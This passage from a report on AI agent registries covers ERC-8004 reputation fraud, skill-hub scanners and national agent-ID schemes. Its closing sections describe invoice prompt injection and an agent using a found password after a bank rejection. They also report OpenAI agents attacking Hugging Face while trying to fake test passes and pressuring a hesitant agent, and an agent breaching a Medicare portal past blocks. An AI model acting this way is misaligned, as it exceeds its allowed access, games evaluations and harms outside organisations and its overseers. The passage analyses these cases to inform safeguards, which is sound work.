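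In SAGA, if the Provider fails, agents can't make new contacts, but those with valid tokens can keep communicating until the tokens expire or are used up. The purchasing network could make a similar compromise by letting the bank rely on a signed status record for up to 15 minutes. At one 5,000-euro payment every six minutes, a thief could get at most three payments, or 15,000 euros, after the last successful check. The registry could also copy its signed records to other servers, so that fewer failures would cut the bank off completely.

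After those 15 minutes, the gate should block the agent's payments. The agent could still match invoices with purchase orders and prepare payments for a person to sign, as in tier 1. Under its 50,000-euro cap, it makes only about ten full-size payments a day, so staff could handle the urgent ones themselves. No new agent should start during the outage, because nobody can confirm its status.

Connections can also fail halfway through a payment, leaving the agent unsure whether the bank has paid. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* addresses a similar problem when an agent obtains a resource from a provider. If nobody can establish the outcome after a timeout, the resource stays in quarantine. The hospital's agent should likewise put the invoice on hold until the bank confirms whether it has paid, because trying again could pay the invoice twice.

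Shutting agents out during an outage isn't always safer. An agent that looks up catalogue prices can keep working, because a wrong price does little harm. If an agent orders blood for operations, a delay could harm a patient. The hospital could arrange for staff to place those orders by phone, or the registry could approve a longer grace period with a low spending limit. If the network allows an emergency override, two named people should have to authorise it, and it should end automatically after a few hours. Otherwise, the override could remain in place after the outage and let in agents the registry has never approved.

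## What have open agent registries shown in practice?

Large agent registries already exist, and researchers have studied one of them in detail. It uses ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents on a blockchain, which lets anyone register an agent without prior checks.

### ERC-8004's three registries

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard so that agents from different organisations could find each other and decide whom to trust. Its authors now come from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on two cheaper ones, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. The standard defines three registries for each blockchain:

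- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and an NFT, a unique digital item that the agent's owner can keep or sell. The NFT can point to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its services.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings from the agent's clients.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks, such as an attestation or the result of someone else re-running the agent's work.

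The Validation Registry comes closest to the evidence that the hospital submits, but Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no confirmed deployment of it on the three main networks by mid-May. A client could consult only what an agent's owner and reviewers had written about it.

Creating the NFT is called minting. An ERC-8004 owner can mint one without giving the address of the registration file and add the address later. Xiong and colleagues count an agent as activated once it has this address, though nobody has to approve the agent and there may be no file at the address. In the purchasing network, by contrast, the registry activates an agent after checking its files.

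### What 173,473 registrations contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every event in the Identity and Reputation registries on the three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They also fetched the registration files as they stood at the end of that period.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Never activated | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
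| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

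Only about 7% of the registered agents had a valid file listing a service. These services are called "live" in the paper's abstract, but the count includes any service listed in a file, even if nothing responds at its address. The share of working agents could therefore be even lower.

An owner may reserve an identity before the agent is ready, so an empty entry isn't necessarily dishonest. But few owners came back to complete them. Among the agents on Ethereum and BSC that got an address after minting, more than 90% got it within a day.

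Ownership was highly concentrated on Ethereum and Base, partly because platforms register agents for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. Ownership was much more even on BSC, but 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on BSC, shared the same description of a trading agent. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey updated after the launch, describes how one wallet can inflate a registry by registering many agents, or many wallets can do so by registering one each. A limit on registrations per wallet would stop only the first method. The second is consistent with people hoping for an airdrop, a giveaway of digital coins to early users.

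*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities across 26 networks on 3 August. BSC had 62% of the identities but 2% of the ratings, while Base had 10.5% of the identities and 79% of the ratings. The paper's totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than those from May, so the two studies evidently count differently, and comparing them doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

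### The price of a good reputation

Suppose the hospital looks up a supplier's agent and finds an average rating of 90. The deployed system accepts ratings from any wallet except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. The reviewer doesn't have to show that it has used the agent, and pays only the transaction fee.

If ratings run from 0 to 100, an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, and someone wants to raise the average to $\tau$, the number of perfect ratings needed, rounded up, is

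$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau - m}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil$$

The median agent needs only one perfect rating to raise its average to 90. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 needs ten, which together cost about 3 cents on Base or 55 cents on Ethereum.

In practice, ratings can fall outside the 0–100 scale, because the contract accepts positive or negative numbers as large as 10³⁸. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Honest reviewers also use different scales, so an average of their ratings has no clear meaning. Some ratings labelled "review" appear to be out of 5 and others out of 100, and some reviewers entered an agent's revenue in dollars.

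An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* was stricter. It limited scores to a range of 0 to 100 and required the agent's signed permission for each reviewer. This requirement would have made it harder for competitors to post bad ratings, but it would have done little to stop inflated ones, since an owner could give permission to its own fake clients. An agent could also have refused permission to dissatisfied clients. According to the draft, requiring permission only partly prevents spam.

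The designers expected clients to choose which reviewers to believe, and other services to rate the reviewers. They never intended the raw average as a measure of trust. Xiong and colleagues reply that such services did not yet exist, and that any service built on these ratings would inherit their faults.

### How the study identified fake reviewers

A new wallet needs money for transaction fees, so someone has to send it some. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on back to the source. They flagged reviewers whose chains led to the same source as probable members of one coordinated group.

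This evidence is circumstantial, because two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange could have the same first funder. The researchers excluded funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but exchanges often pay from ordinary wallets, and the paper doesn't describe removing those. It also doesn't estimate how many honest reviewers the method flags by mistake. With only 76 reviewers on BSC, a few errors would noticeably change the percentage.

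The reviewers' behaviour strengthens the evidence of coordination, at least for the largest groups. On BSC, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total there. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the wallets then became inactive. The operator funded them through a smart contract, so the main method would probably have missed them. The flagged share may be too low in some places and too high in others.

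Coordination also doesn't prove an intent to deceive. A company that tests agents automatically and posts the results from several wallets would look much the same. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings typically raised an agent's score by 11 points, which fits paid promotion. On BSC, they typically lowered it by 9. On Base, about 41% of the rated agents had no file address at all, so it is unclear what a client could have used before rating them. Automated scoring of every registry entry seems a better explanation there than promotion.

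### Recommendations and the proposers' response

Xiong and colleagues recommend giving the Identity Registry a standard test of whether an agent is live and hiding inactive agents from search. This would filter out empty entries, but a script that can register thousands of agents can also give each one a valid file and a working web page.

Their other five recommendations concern ratings:

- Define a unit and a permitted range for each type of rating.
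- Replace the average with a median or something similar, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Tie each rating to a payment or task that others can verify.
- Make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example with a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
- Group wallets that probably belong to one person, and limit the influence of the group.

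Requiring a payment would help less than it appears to, because fraudsters can pay their own agents and keep the money. A deposit is a stronger deterrent if someone can settle disputes fairly. Grouping wallets by who funded them could exclude honest reviewers who use the same exchange. The researchers have not tested any of these changes.

The researchers sent their findings to the standard's proposers at Ethereum and revised the paper in response to their feedback. They don't report what the proposers said or whether the standard will change. A separate Ethereum proposal, *ERC-8126*, would add five kinds of verification and a risk score from 0 to 100 for agents registered under ERC-8004.

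### How much the lack of checks explains

The study is strong evidence that a registry entry and a high rating can't replace evidence about an agent. Both are almost free, and people produced them in bulk. It also shows that a requirement achieves little if it is easy to meet. Most BSC agents had a correctly formatted file, but few of those files listed a service.

Reviewers can attach a proof of payment to a rating, but the system doesn't check it, so the proof doesn't make the rating more reliable. On Base, 92.6% of ratings with such a proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The purchasing network should expect similar results if it accepts test reports without checking who ran the tests.

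But the study can't show that real evidence requirements would work, because none of the three blockchains had any, leaving no comparison group. Removing the bad entries from today's data doesn't show what a stricter registry would contain either, because a requirement would change who applies and what they fake.

The lack of checks may not be the main cause of the empty entries. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined directories of agent tools that also lacked proper vetting. No directory had more than 6.75% broken links or 4.25% empty entries. ERC-8004 was measured differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something else, perhaps the hope of free coins, encouraged people to register agents they never meant to run.

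Rating an agent costs about 20 times as much on Ethereum as on Base, and Ethereum had a much smaller share of suspicious ratings. It also had the smallest share of agents with a listed service. The blockchains differ in too many other ways to attribute either result to the fee.

The researchers also did not establish that anyone lost money because of a false rating. Among the Base agents whose payments they could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents. An empty entry can't be used to cheat anyone, so the number of empty entries is a poor guide to how much harm a stricter registry would prevent.

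Even with better ratings, owners would still be able to avoid the consequences of their agents' behavior. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of agent markets, distinguishes an identity in the software from a lasting economic identity, and finds that ERC-8004 provides only the first. An owner can escape a bad record by minting a new agent, or sell a well-rated agent's NFT, which keeps its ratings even if the buyer runs different software. The purchasing network avoids both problems only if it verifies the sponsor and requires new approval when the sponsor changes.

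### Registries that check their entries

No published study appears to have made the same measurements in a registry that examines agents before admitting them. The nearest comparisons come from hubs for agent skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a task. A skill can use whatever access the agent has. Some hubs automatically scan skills for signs of an attack.

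*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined ClawHub, a hub with 65,175 skills in June 2026. ClawHub's three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. To find out which scanners were right, two people reviewed 180 skills from a pool of 276 whose exact files the researchers still had.

| Scanner | Skills of concern that it flagged | Acceptable skills that it passed |
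|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 81% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 95% |
| VirusTotal, which combines many virus scanners | 25% | 85% |

Even among the skills that no scanner flagged, the reviewers would have sent an estimated 24% to a person for a closer look. These rates apply to the pool of 276, not to the whole hub, and a "skill of concern" is not necessarily malicious.

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, looked only for deliberate attacks and got better results. The best scanner in use at a hub missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. If a hub received 10,000 skills and 1% were malicious, the scanner would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones but also flag about 1,760 harmless ones, so only one warning in 20 would be correct. Scanners caused many of the false alarms by treating sensitive operations,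 such as using a password, as suspicious even when the task required them. The hospital's agent, which has to log in to a bank, could easily trigger the same alarm. A registry could use such scanners to decide what its examiners read first, but not to approve or refuse agents automatically.

*MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of 150,108 skills from seven hubs, in which reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were in the three hubs that claim to run security checks. Attackers therefore get past the checks, but these counts don't show whether the checks help, because the hubs differ in size and popularity and nobody counted the malicious skills that the checks kept out.

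*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) compares tool directories. In June 2025, Sohail could reach 20 of 29 servers listed in the official MCP registry and 56 of 150 sampled from Smithery, a commercial directory. The Smithery sample deliberately included little-used servers, and neither figure measures the effect of checking servers before listing them.

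A registry that introduces evidence requirements could produce better data itself. It could admit a random sample of low-risk applicants under the old rules, cap what their agents can spend, and compare those agents' losses with the losses of agents that had to supply evidence. It would also have to count the honest sponsors who gave up on applying.

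## Which governments are building agent registries, and who would run them?

A credential from the purchasing network's registry is of little use to a supplier outside the network. A government could get many more organisations to accept the same record, and several started work on this in 2026. China has published national guidance, Estonia has a bill, Singapore is running trials, and the United States has a set of design principles. None of these requires companies or individuals to register their agents. The European Union will require registration, but only for AI systems in certain high-risk uses. India's rules for trading algorithms are narrower, but brokers already have to follow them.

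The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Scheme | Legal force | Who registers | Evidence | What happens to an unregistered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's standards | Voluntary guidance | Organisations that choose to follow them | Identity and a description of capabilities | No legal penalty, but systems that follow the standards may refuse it |
| Estonia's agent code | A bill with cabinet approval | Private individuals who want a code | A link to the person; the technical details are undecided | Nothing changes |
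| Singapore's internal registry | A government tool in development | Public agencies | The agent's owner and activity | Not announced |
| Singapore's domain-name trial | None | Undecided | Undecided | Nothing changes |
| NIST's design tenets | Guidance | Nobody | None | Nothing changes |
| The EU's database | Binding, from December 2027 | Providers of listed high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | Documents, including a declaration that the system meets the law | The provider may have to pay a fine |

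### China's identity codes

China's market regulator and standards administration first presented seven documents on AI agents, GB/Z 185.1 to 185.7, on 22 May 2026, as Darth Sahara reported in *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (2026). The documents are recommendations, so companies may ignore them. According to Lin and Zhang, writing for the Chinese news service ECNS, they cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, capability descriptions, finding agents on other systems, interaction between agents, and tool use.

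The second and third documents describe most of what a registry does. An operator registers an agent, gives it a unique code, creates an account and issues credentials. The operator can later suspend, restore or revoke the agent's identity. Before two agents work together, each has to authenticate itself, and its access rights depend on its credentials and the result of that check. Including suspension is useful because AIP and ANS, the two internet proposals for agent credentials discussed earlier, have no full equivalent.

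None of the news reports mentions a test that an agent must pass before it gets a code. The hospital could describe its agent as able to pay invoices, and a supplier could trace the agent through its code, even if nobody had checked whether the agent pays the same invoice twice.

At a conference in Beijing in July, the organisers issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries. The three blockchains have far more registrations, at 173,473, but a registry may be small because it is selective or because it is new. The number of services that refuse agents without a code would be more informative.

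More than 70 organisations helped write the documents, and their aims were partly commercial. Developers currently have to build a separate connection for each pair of incompatible systems. State television said that standard components would lower development costs and bring products to market sooner (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). If the largest Chinese platforms adopt the codes, smaller developers may need a code to reach customers, even though the law doesn't require one. Darth Sahara expects the standards' influence to depend on adoption, compatibility tests and how well they fit with international protocols. Lin and Zhang report plans for English, Russian and Arabic versions and for cooperation with countries in Southeast Asia.

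### Estonia's agent code

An Estonian e-resident, a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity, uses Anthropic's Claude to deal with the tax authority and manage bank accounts, and only occasionally enters a code himself. The tax authority and the bank can't tell his actions from Claude's. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* cites such cases as the reason for new rules.

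Estonia has already solved a similar problem for human helpers. *Built for Delegation*, a personal essay by Ilves (2026), explains that an accountant files a client's taxes under her own identity, with rights that the client has granted. The system records who gave the permission, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. It identifies both people by their personal codes, the eleven-digit numbers that every Estonian register uses. An AI agent has no such number, so the system can't record it as the one receiving permission.

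In June 2026, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal to give AI agents ID codes. People and companies could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or acting up to a financial limit, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* presented the proposal as a chance to shape an international standard. Some foreign press reported that Estonia was about to grant legal rights to bots.

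Officials soon played this down. In ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, Anni Lehari, who leads the state's AI agent project, Aruait, called the talk of personal codes a communications tactic. She didn't want to attach an unpredictable technology to the number that trust in the digital state depends on. She also said that the state lacks both an overview of AI use in its 800 direct public services and a secure way to allow it. Aruait has a budget of 1 million euros and runs until the end of 2028.

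The autumn bill is narrower than the June plan. A person could register an additional "agent code" for use when software acts for them, and a central database would show whose agent it is. Each person may register only one agent. Companies can't register for now, so the hospital would have to wait.

Ilves describes a slightly different design, in which the code belongs to a person's "linked machine identity" and any number of agents can act through it. People would not have to register again each time they change software. But if one of a person's five agents filed a false tax return, the code would identify the person responsible, not the agent that filed it.

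Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of comments and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its main technical objection is that a code proves nothing by itself. Estonians' personal codes appear on invoices and class lists, but a thief who knows one still needs the owner's ID card and PINs. An agent would need an equally strong way to log in and sign. If its login were weaker and its owner had given it all their permissions, an attacker would target the agent instead.

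Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, replied that technical work is proceeding in parallel and that the law should be ready when the technology is. If the engineers find that agents can't have secure logins, she said, nobody has to use the codes and the state will have spent little. That is a fair answer to the complaint about wasted money, but it doesn't address Cybernetica's concern about what happens if the state goes ahead with a weak login.

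The industry association ITL wanted it to be clearer that the person remains responsible for the agent, which Vahtras's government also says it intends. According to Kivipuur's opinion piece *Kas loovutame oma isiku- ja tahtevabaduse algoritmidele?*, the competition authority pointed out that nobody had assessed the economic risks and benefits of the codes, including the plan to offer them to e-residents. The piece also criticises the lack of a data-protection assessment. No ministry had approved the bill by the deadline for comments.

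The cabinet approved the bill anyway on 12 November (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). The bill would amend the Public Information Act (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). In early December, the cabinet's approval was still the latest reported step. Vahtras had hoped to change the law by the end of the year, but parliament would have only two sitting weeks left after a recess, and the budget still needed a final vote (ERR News, *Opposition stalls 2027 budget and climate law debates*).

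### Singapore's two experiments

Singapore is still assessing whether it needs a national registry. IMDA, the regulator that published the agent testing kit, is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to find out whether the domain name system (DNS) can identify agents. DNS translates a name such as hospital.example into the numerical address of a server. The trial is part of the government's assessment, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*.

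On 4 November, Singaporean member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed an open registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. She compared it to Singpass, the digital identity Singaporeans use for public services. Jasmin Lau, a minister of state, answered that the government would first see what works in industry and build common infrastructure only where companies can't fill a gap.

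Starting with existing infrastructure is cheaper than building a registry that nobody uses. But the choice of partners could influence the result, because GoDaddy, which already runs an agent naming service based on domain names, would benefit if Singapore chose DNS.

The second experiment is a registry for the government's own agents. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that the Government Technology Agency was developing it for about 150,000 public officers, as part of a digital assistant that some of them were already testing. The registry will track who owns each agent and what it does. Separate controls can stop an agent from deleting files or sending emails outside the government, and these controls stay in place if an agency replaces the underlying AI tool.

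A government can make rules for its own staff without a new law, and it can inspect the computers their agents run on. Even if the internal registry works well, that would not show that a national one would work, because separate organizations, such as a hospital and its suppliers, have no common employer who could impose such controls.

### NIST's design tenets

In the United States, NIST is working on how organisations should identify agents, but it has no registry of its own. The work began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), which consists largely of questions. NIST asked which details an agent's identity must include, whether those details should be permanent or last for one task, and whether to tie an identity to particular hardware, software or organisations. It also asked how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

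The paper drew more than 600 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said the agency normally starts such projects when standards are more mature, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). Most respondents, like NIST, preferred adapting existing standards to inventing new ones. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* mentions OAuth and OpenID Connect, two widely used login standards, as candidates. In a post in August, NIST argued that many of the problems with agents have affected identity systems for decades.

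*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post published on 27 October, followed with ten tenets. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). Each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should step in when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should not depend on what it decides to try. It should also leave a record of its actions that it can't alter.

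The bank's ceiling on the hospital's payments already limits what the agent may do, regardless of what it decides to try. NIST uses the example of a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate access. To prevent this, an organisation has to combine several principles, including narrow permissions and access rules that always produce the same decision for the same request.

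In its tenets, NIST wants every agent to have an identity, whereas Vahtras describes the code in the Estonian bill as an additional code for the person. NIST's approach makes it easier to stop one faulty agent, while Estonia's is easier for someone whose software changes every week. An agent identity linked to a person's code could offer both advantages.

NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. Companies aren't legally required to follow any of this. The project's title now refers to "SI agents" because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of AI.

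### The EU's database of high-risk systems

Of these schemes, only the EU's AI Act of 2024 makes registration mandatory. A company must register a high-risk AI system in a database that the European Commission runs before putting the system on the market for one of the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems.

An entry contains the provider's name and contact details, the system's name and intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and how it works, and the countries where it is available. It also shows whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled. The provider adds the instructions for use, a declaration that the system complies with the Act, and an outside assessor's certificate if there is one. For most of the listed uses, the provider may assess the system itself. The public can read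 most entries, but those on policing, migration and border control are in a restricted section.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The database covers the listed uses, so the relevant date for registration is 2 December 2027.

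Paying invoices isn't on the list, so the hospital's agent wouldn't need an entry. A system that ranks emergency patients by urgency would need one, and a public hospital would also have to register that it uses the system. The database would be of limited use to a relying party because it describes a product and contains no hashes, credentials or record of which copies are running. Software also doesn't have to check the database before dealing with the system. A provider that fails to register risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but its system would continue to run until an authority intervened.

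### A registry run by the state

A state already knows which people and companies exist, so it can tie an agent to someone a court can hold responsible. It can also offer free registration, which helps small developers, and require public services to accept that registration.

The main risk is to privacy. If every service checks an agent's registration against a central database, the state can see that someone's agent contacted a clinic, a union or a divorce lawyer. Chan and colleagues raised this surveillance concern in their 2024 proposal for agent identifiers. An agent could instead carry a recently signed status record, which services could check without contacting the state each time. The database could still be stolen, however. Speakers at an industry conference covered by Biometric Update pointed out that national identity databases are occasionally breached.

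One fault can also affect a whole country. In 2017, Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 ID cards because of a flaw in their chips. If agents used the same system, a similar flaw would stop the agents as well as their owners.

Countries would need agreements to recognize each other's agent registrations. In public services, EU countries have to accept one another's approved digital identities for people and companies, but that rule doesn't cover an agent's permissions or test results. A developer without a local identity may be unable to register. Estonia's plan to include e-residents would reduce this problem, but it would also open registration to people whom Estonian courts can't easily reach.

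### Competing registrars

Several private bodies could issue credentials under common rules, roughly as in the draft US bill that would let the Federal Trade Commission authorise independent certifiers. A small developer could compare prices, an outage at one registrar would leave the others working, and no registrar would see every agent. A registrar could also operate in several countries, so sponsors would not have to apply in each.

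But sponsors choose and pay their registrars, so registrars have a reason to be lenient. The company TRUSTe, for example, certified websites without doing many of its checks. Competition could make registrars more lenient, because a strict one would lose customers to a lax one.

Relying parties are also vulnerable to failures at the weakest registrar they accept. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Browsers trusted DigiNotar as much as any larger issuer, so visitors saw no warning. The purchasing network could protect itself by accepting only registrars that an outside body audits and that pay for losses caused by checks they skip. But these rules raise costs and may leave only a few large registrars.

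### A platform company

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID already gives identities to companies' agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops distinguish legitimate agents from malicious bots, and Google has a protocol for payments by agents. These companies can move faster than a legislature. If they also host the agent, they can check its code and refuse to start it, which a ministry that only keeps a database can't do. Their systems work in most countries where they have customers, so an agent's credentials are recognized across borders almost automatically.

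Their position also gives them the most power to misuse a registry. A platform that hosts an agent, checks its status and handles its payments can see nearly everything the agent's sponsor does. It may favour its own agents, and a small developer has few alternatives if the platform rejects its application. Zhang and Xu warn about this barrier to entry. Wrongly suspending a sponsor's account would stop all of its agents at once. A network that accepted only platform identities would exclude agents that run on their sponsors' own servers.

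### The domain name system

DNS avoids several of these problems because no single organisation runs all of it. Hundreds of companies sell domain names, an ordinary name costs perhaps 10 to 20 euros a year, and software in every country can look one up. Servers keep temporary copies of the records, so many lookups still work during an outage.

The same copies delay revocation. If a record can be kept for an hour, a supplier's computer may treat an agent as valid for up to an hour after it is revoked. At the rate in the stolen-key example, a thief could take another 50,000 euros in that time. The network would need a separate, faster status check for payments.

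It is also hard to tell who is behind a domain name. Lookalike names can mislead people, and many registrars hide the owner's details from the public. This protects people who run agents at home but makes it harder for a supplier to find someone to sue. DNS records are also public, so listing agents there could help attackers find them. People without a domain would have to buy one or use a name under a company's domain, which would make them depend on a platform again.

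### Dividing the work

The operators in this comparison could share the work. For the purchasing network, the national company register could confirm that the hospital exists, and the hospital's domain could show where to reach its agent. Accredited laboratories could compete to test how the agent handles invoices. The network's own registry would combine all this evidence, issue the credential and decide whether to admit the agent.

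With this arrangement, the state wouldn't see the agent's payments, and a laboratory couldn't admit an agent on its own. A failure at the company register would delay new applications without stopping agents that already have credentials. The network's registry would still be a single point of failure for live status checks, so it would need the backup servers and time-limited status records described earlier.

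A supplier in Singapore could accept parts of the hospital's credential separately. Confirming that the hospital is a registered company should be fairly easy, because banks already do this for foreign customers. Accepting the test results is harder, because the supplier would have to trust a laboratory it doesn't know, and a test on euro invoices may not cover Singapore's tax rules or payment systems. The hospital's agent might need extra local trials, or a lower spending limit, to trade there.

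## What can a properly credentialed agent still do wrong?

The hospital's agent can still do harm after it has passed every check and even a supplier in Singapore has accepted its credential. A stranger's text can redirect it, or it can pursue its task by means that nobody approved. Two incidents in 2026 showed how far agents can go in using unapproved means.

### Hostile text in an invoice

A fraudster breaks into the glove company's email and adds a line of white text to an invoice, claiming that the company has changed banks and that the hospital's finance department has approved the new account. A clerk wouldn't see the line, but the agent reads it with the rest of the page. If the agent treats it as an instruction, it orders a payment to the fraudster, even though its credential is genuine, nobody has stolen its key, and its files match the approved hashes.

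A properly credentialed agent can still be misled by prompt injection. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, checks on an agent's components made almost no difference to how often these attacks succeeded. NIST's questions about agent identity list prompt injection separately from authorisation and auditing, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Registration helps mainly after the payment. Investigators can trace the signed order to the hospital, to version 3 and, if there is an instance ID, to the run that read the invoice. But the order doesn't identify the fraudster, because the invoice came from the real account of the glove company, which is also a victim.

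The registry can suspend the agent within minutes, but the fraudster can send the same invoice to other hospitals. The registry can search the manifests for agents with the same model and invoice reader and warn their sponsors. It also has a record of who is responsible for the payment. The glove company can still demand its money from the hospital. The hospital's contracts with the glove company and the model's provider determine whether it can recover its loss from either of them, so the network should settle that in its membership rules.

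SpruceID, a digital identity company, compares prompt injection to attempts to fool a face-recognition system, which designers expect and counter with several layers of defence. It argues that limits on an agent's authority limit the damage from a successful injection, and that signatures trace every action to a responsible party. The first claim is mostly right in the hospital's case, because the bank would reject an account that isn't on the approved list. But hidden text could still lead the agent to pay a false invoice to an approved supplier, and the bank would allow up to 50,000 euros of such payments a day. The second claim is weaker, because the responsible party in the record is the agent's sponsor, not whoever wrote the hidden text.

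### An approved task by unapproved means

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose the hospital tells its agent to settle all overdue invoices by Friday, and the bank rejects one payment. An agent that keeps trying might find an accountant's password in a shared folder and use it to make the payment. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a security flaw or use a forgotten login to gain more access.

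Registration helps less in this case. The bank's log would show the accountant's name, so nothing would lead investigators to the agent. Suspending the agent's credential wouldn't cancel the accountant's password, so someone would have to stop the program itself. Liability is simpler, though, because the hospital chose the agent and gave it the task. Trials before approval might reveal this kind of conduct, but agents don't always behave in use as they do in tests.

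### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in closed environments and intended each to work alone. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

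The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass. Many had tasks with no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An invoice agent should therefore have an easy way to report that it can't complete a payment.

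METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent's message can therefore misdirect another, much as hidden text in an invoice can, even when both agents belong to the same company.

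Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. An alarm inside OpenAI on 19 July started a separate investigation. The next day, the companies compared their findings and found the same stolen logins in both cases. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

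### The Medicare portal

A month earlier, another internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of a test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent met blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The agent reached non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records.

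OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing old test runs; the government's systems had not detected it. On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister without mentioning the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The company said it had spent the intervening time "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

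### Analysis: would a registry have helped?

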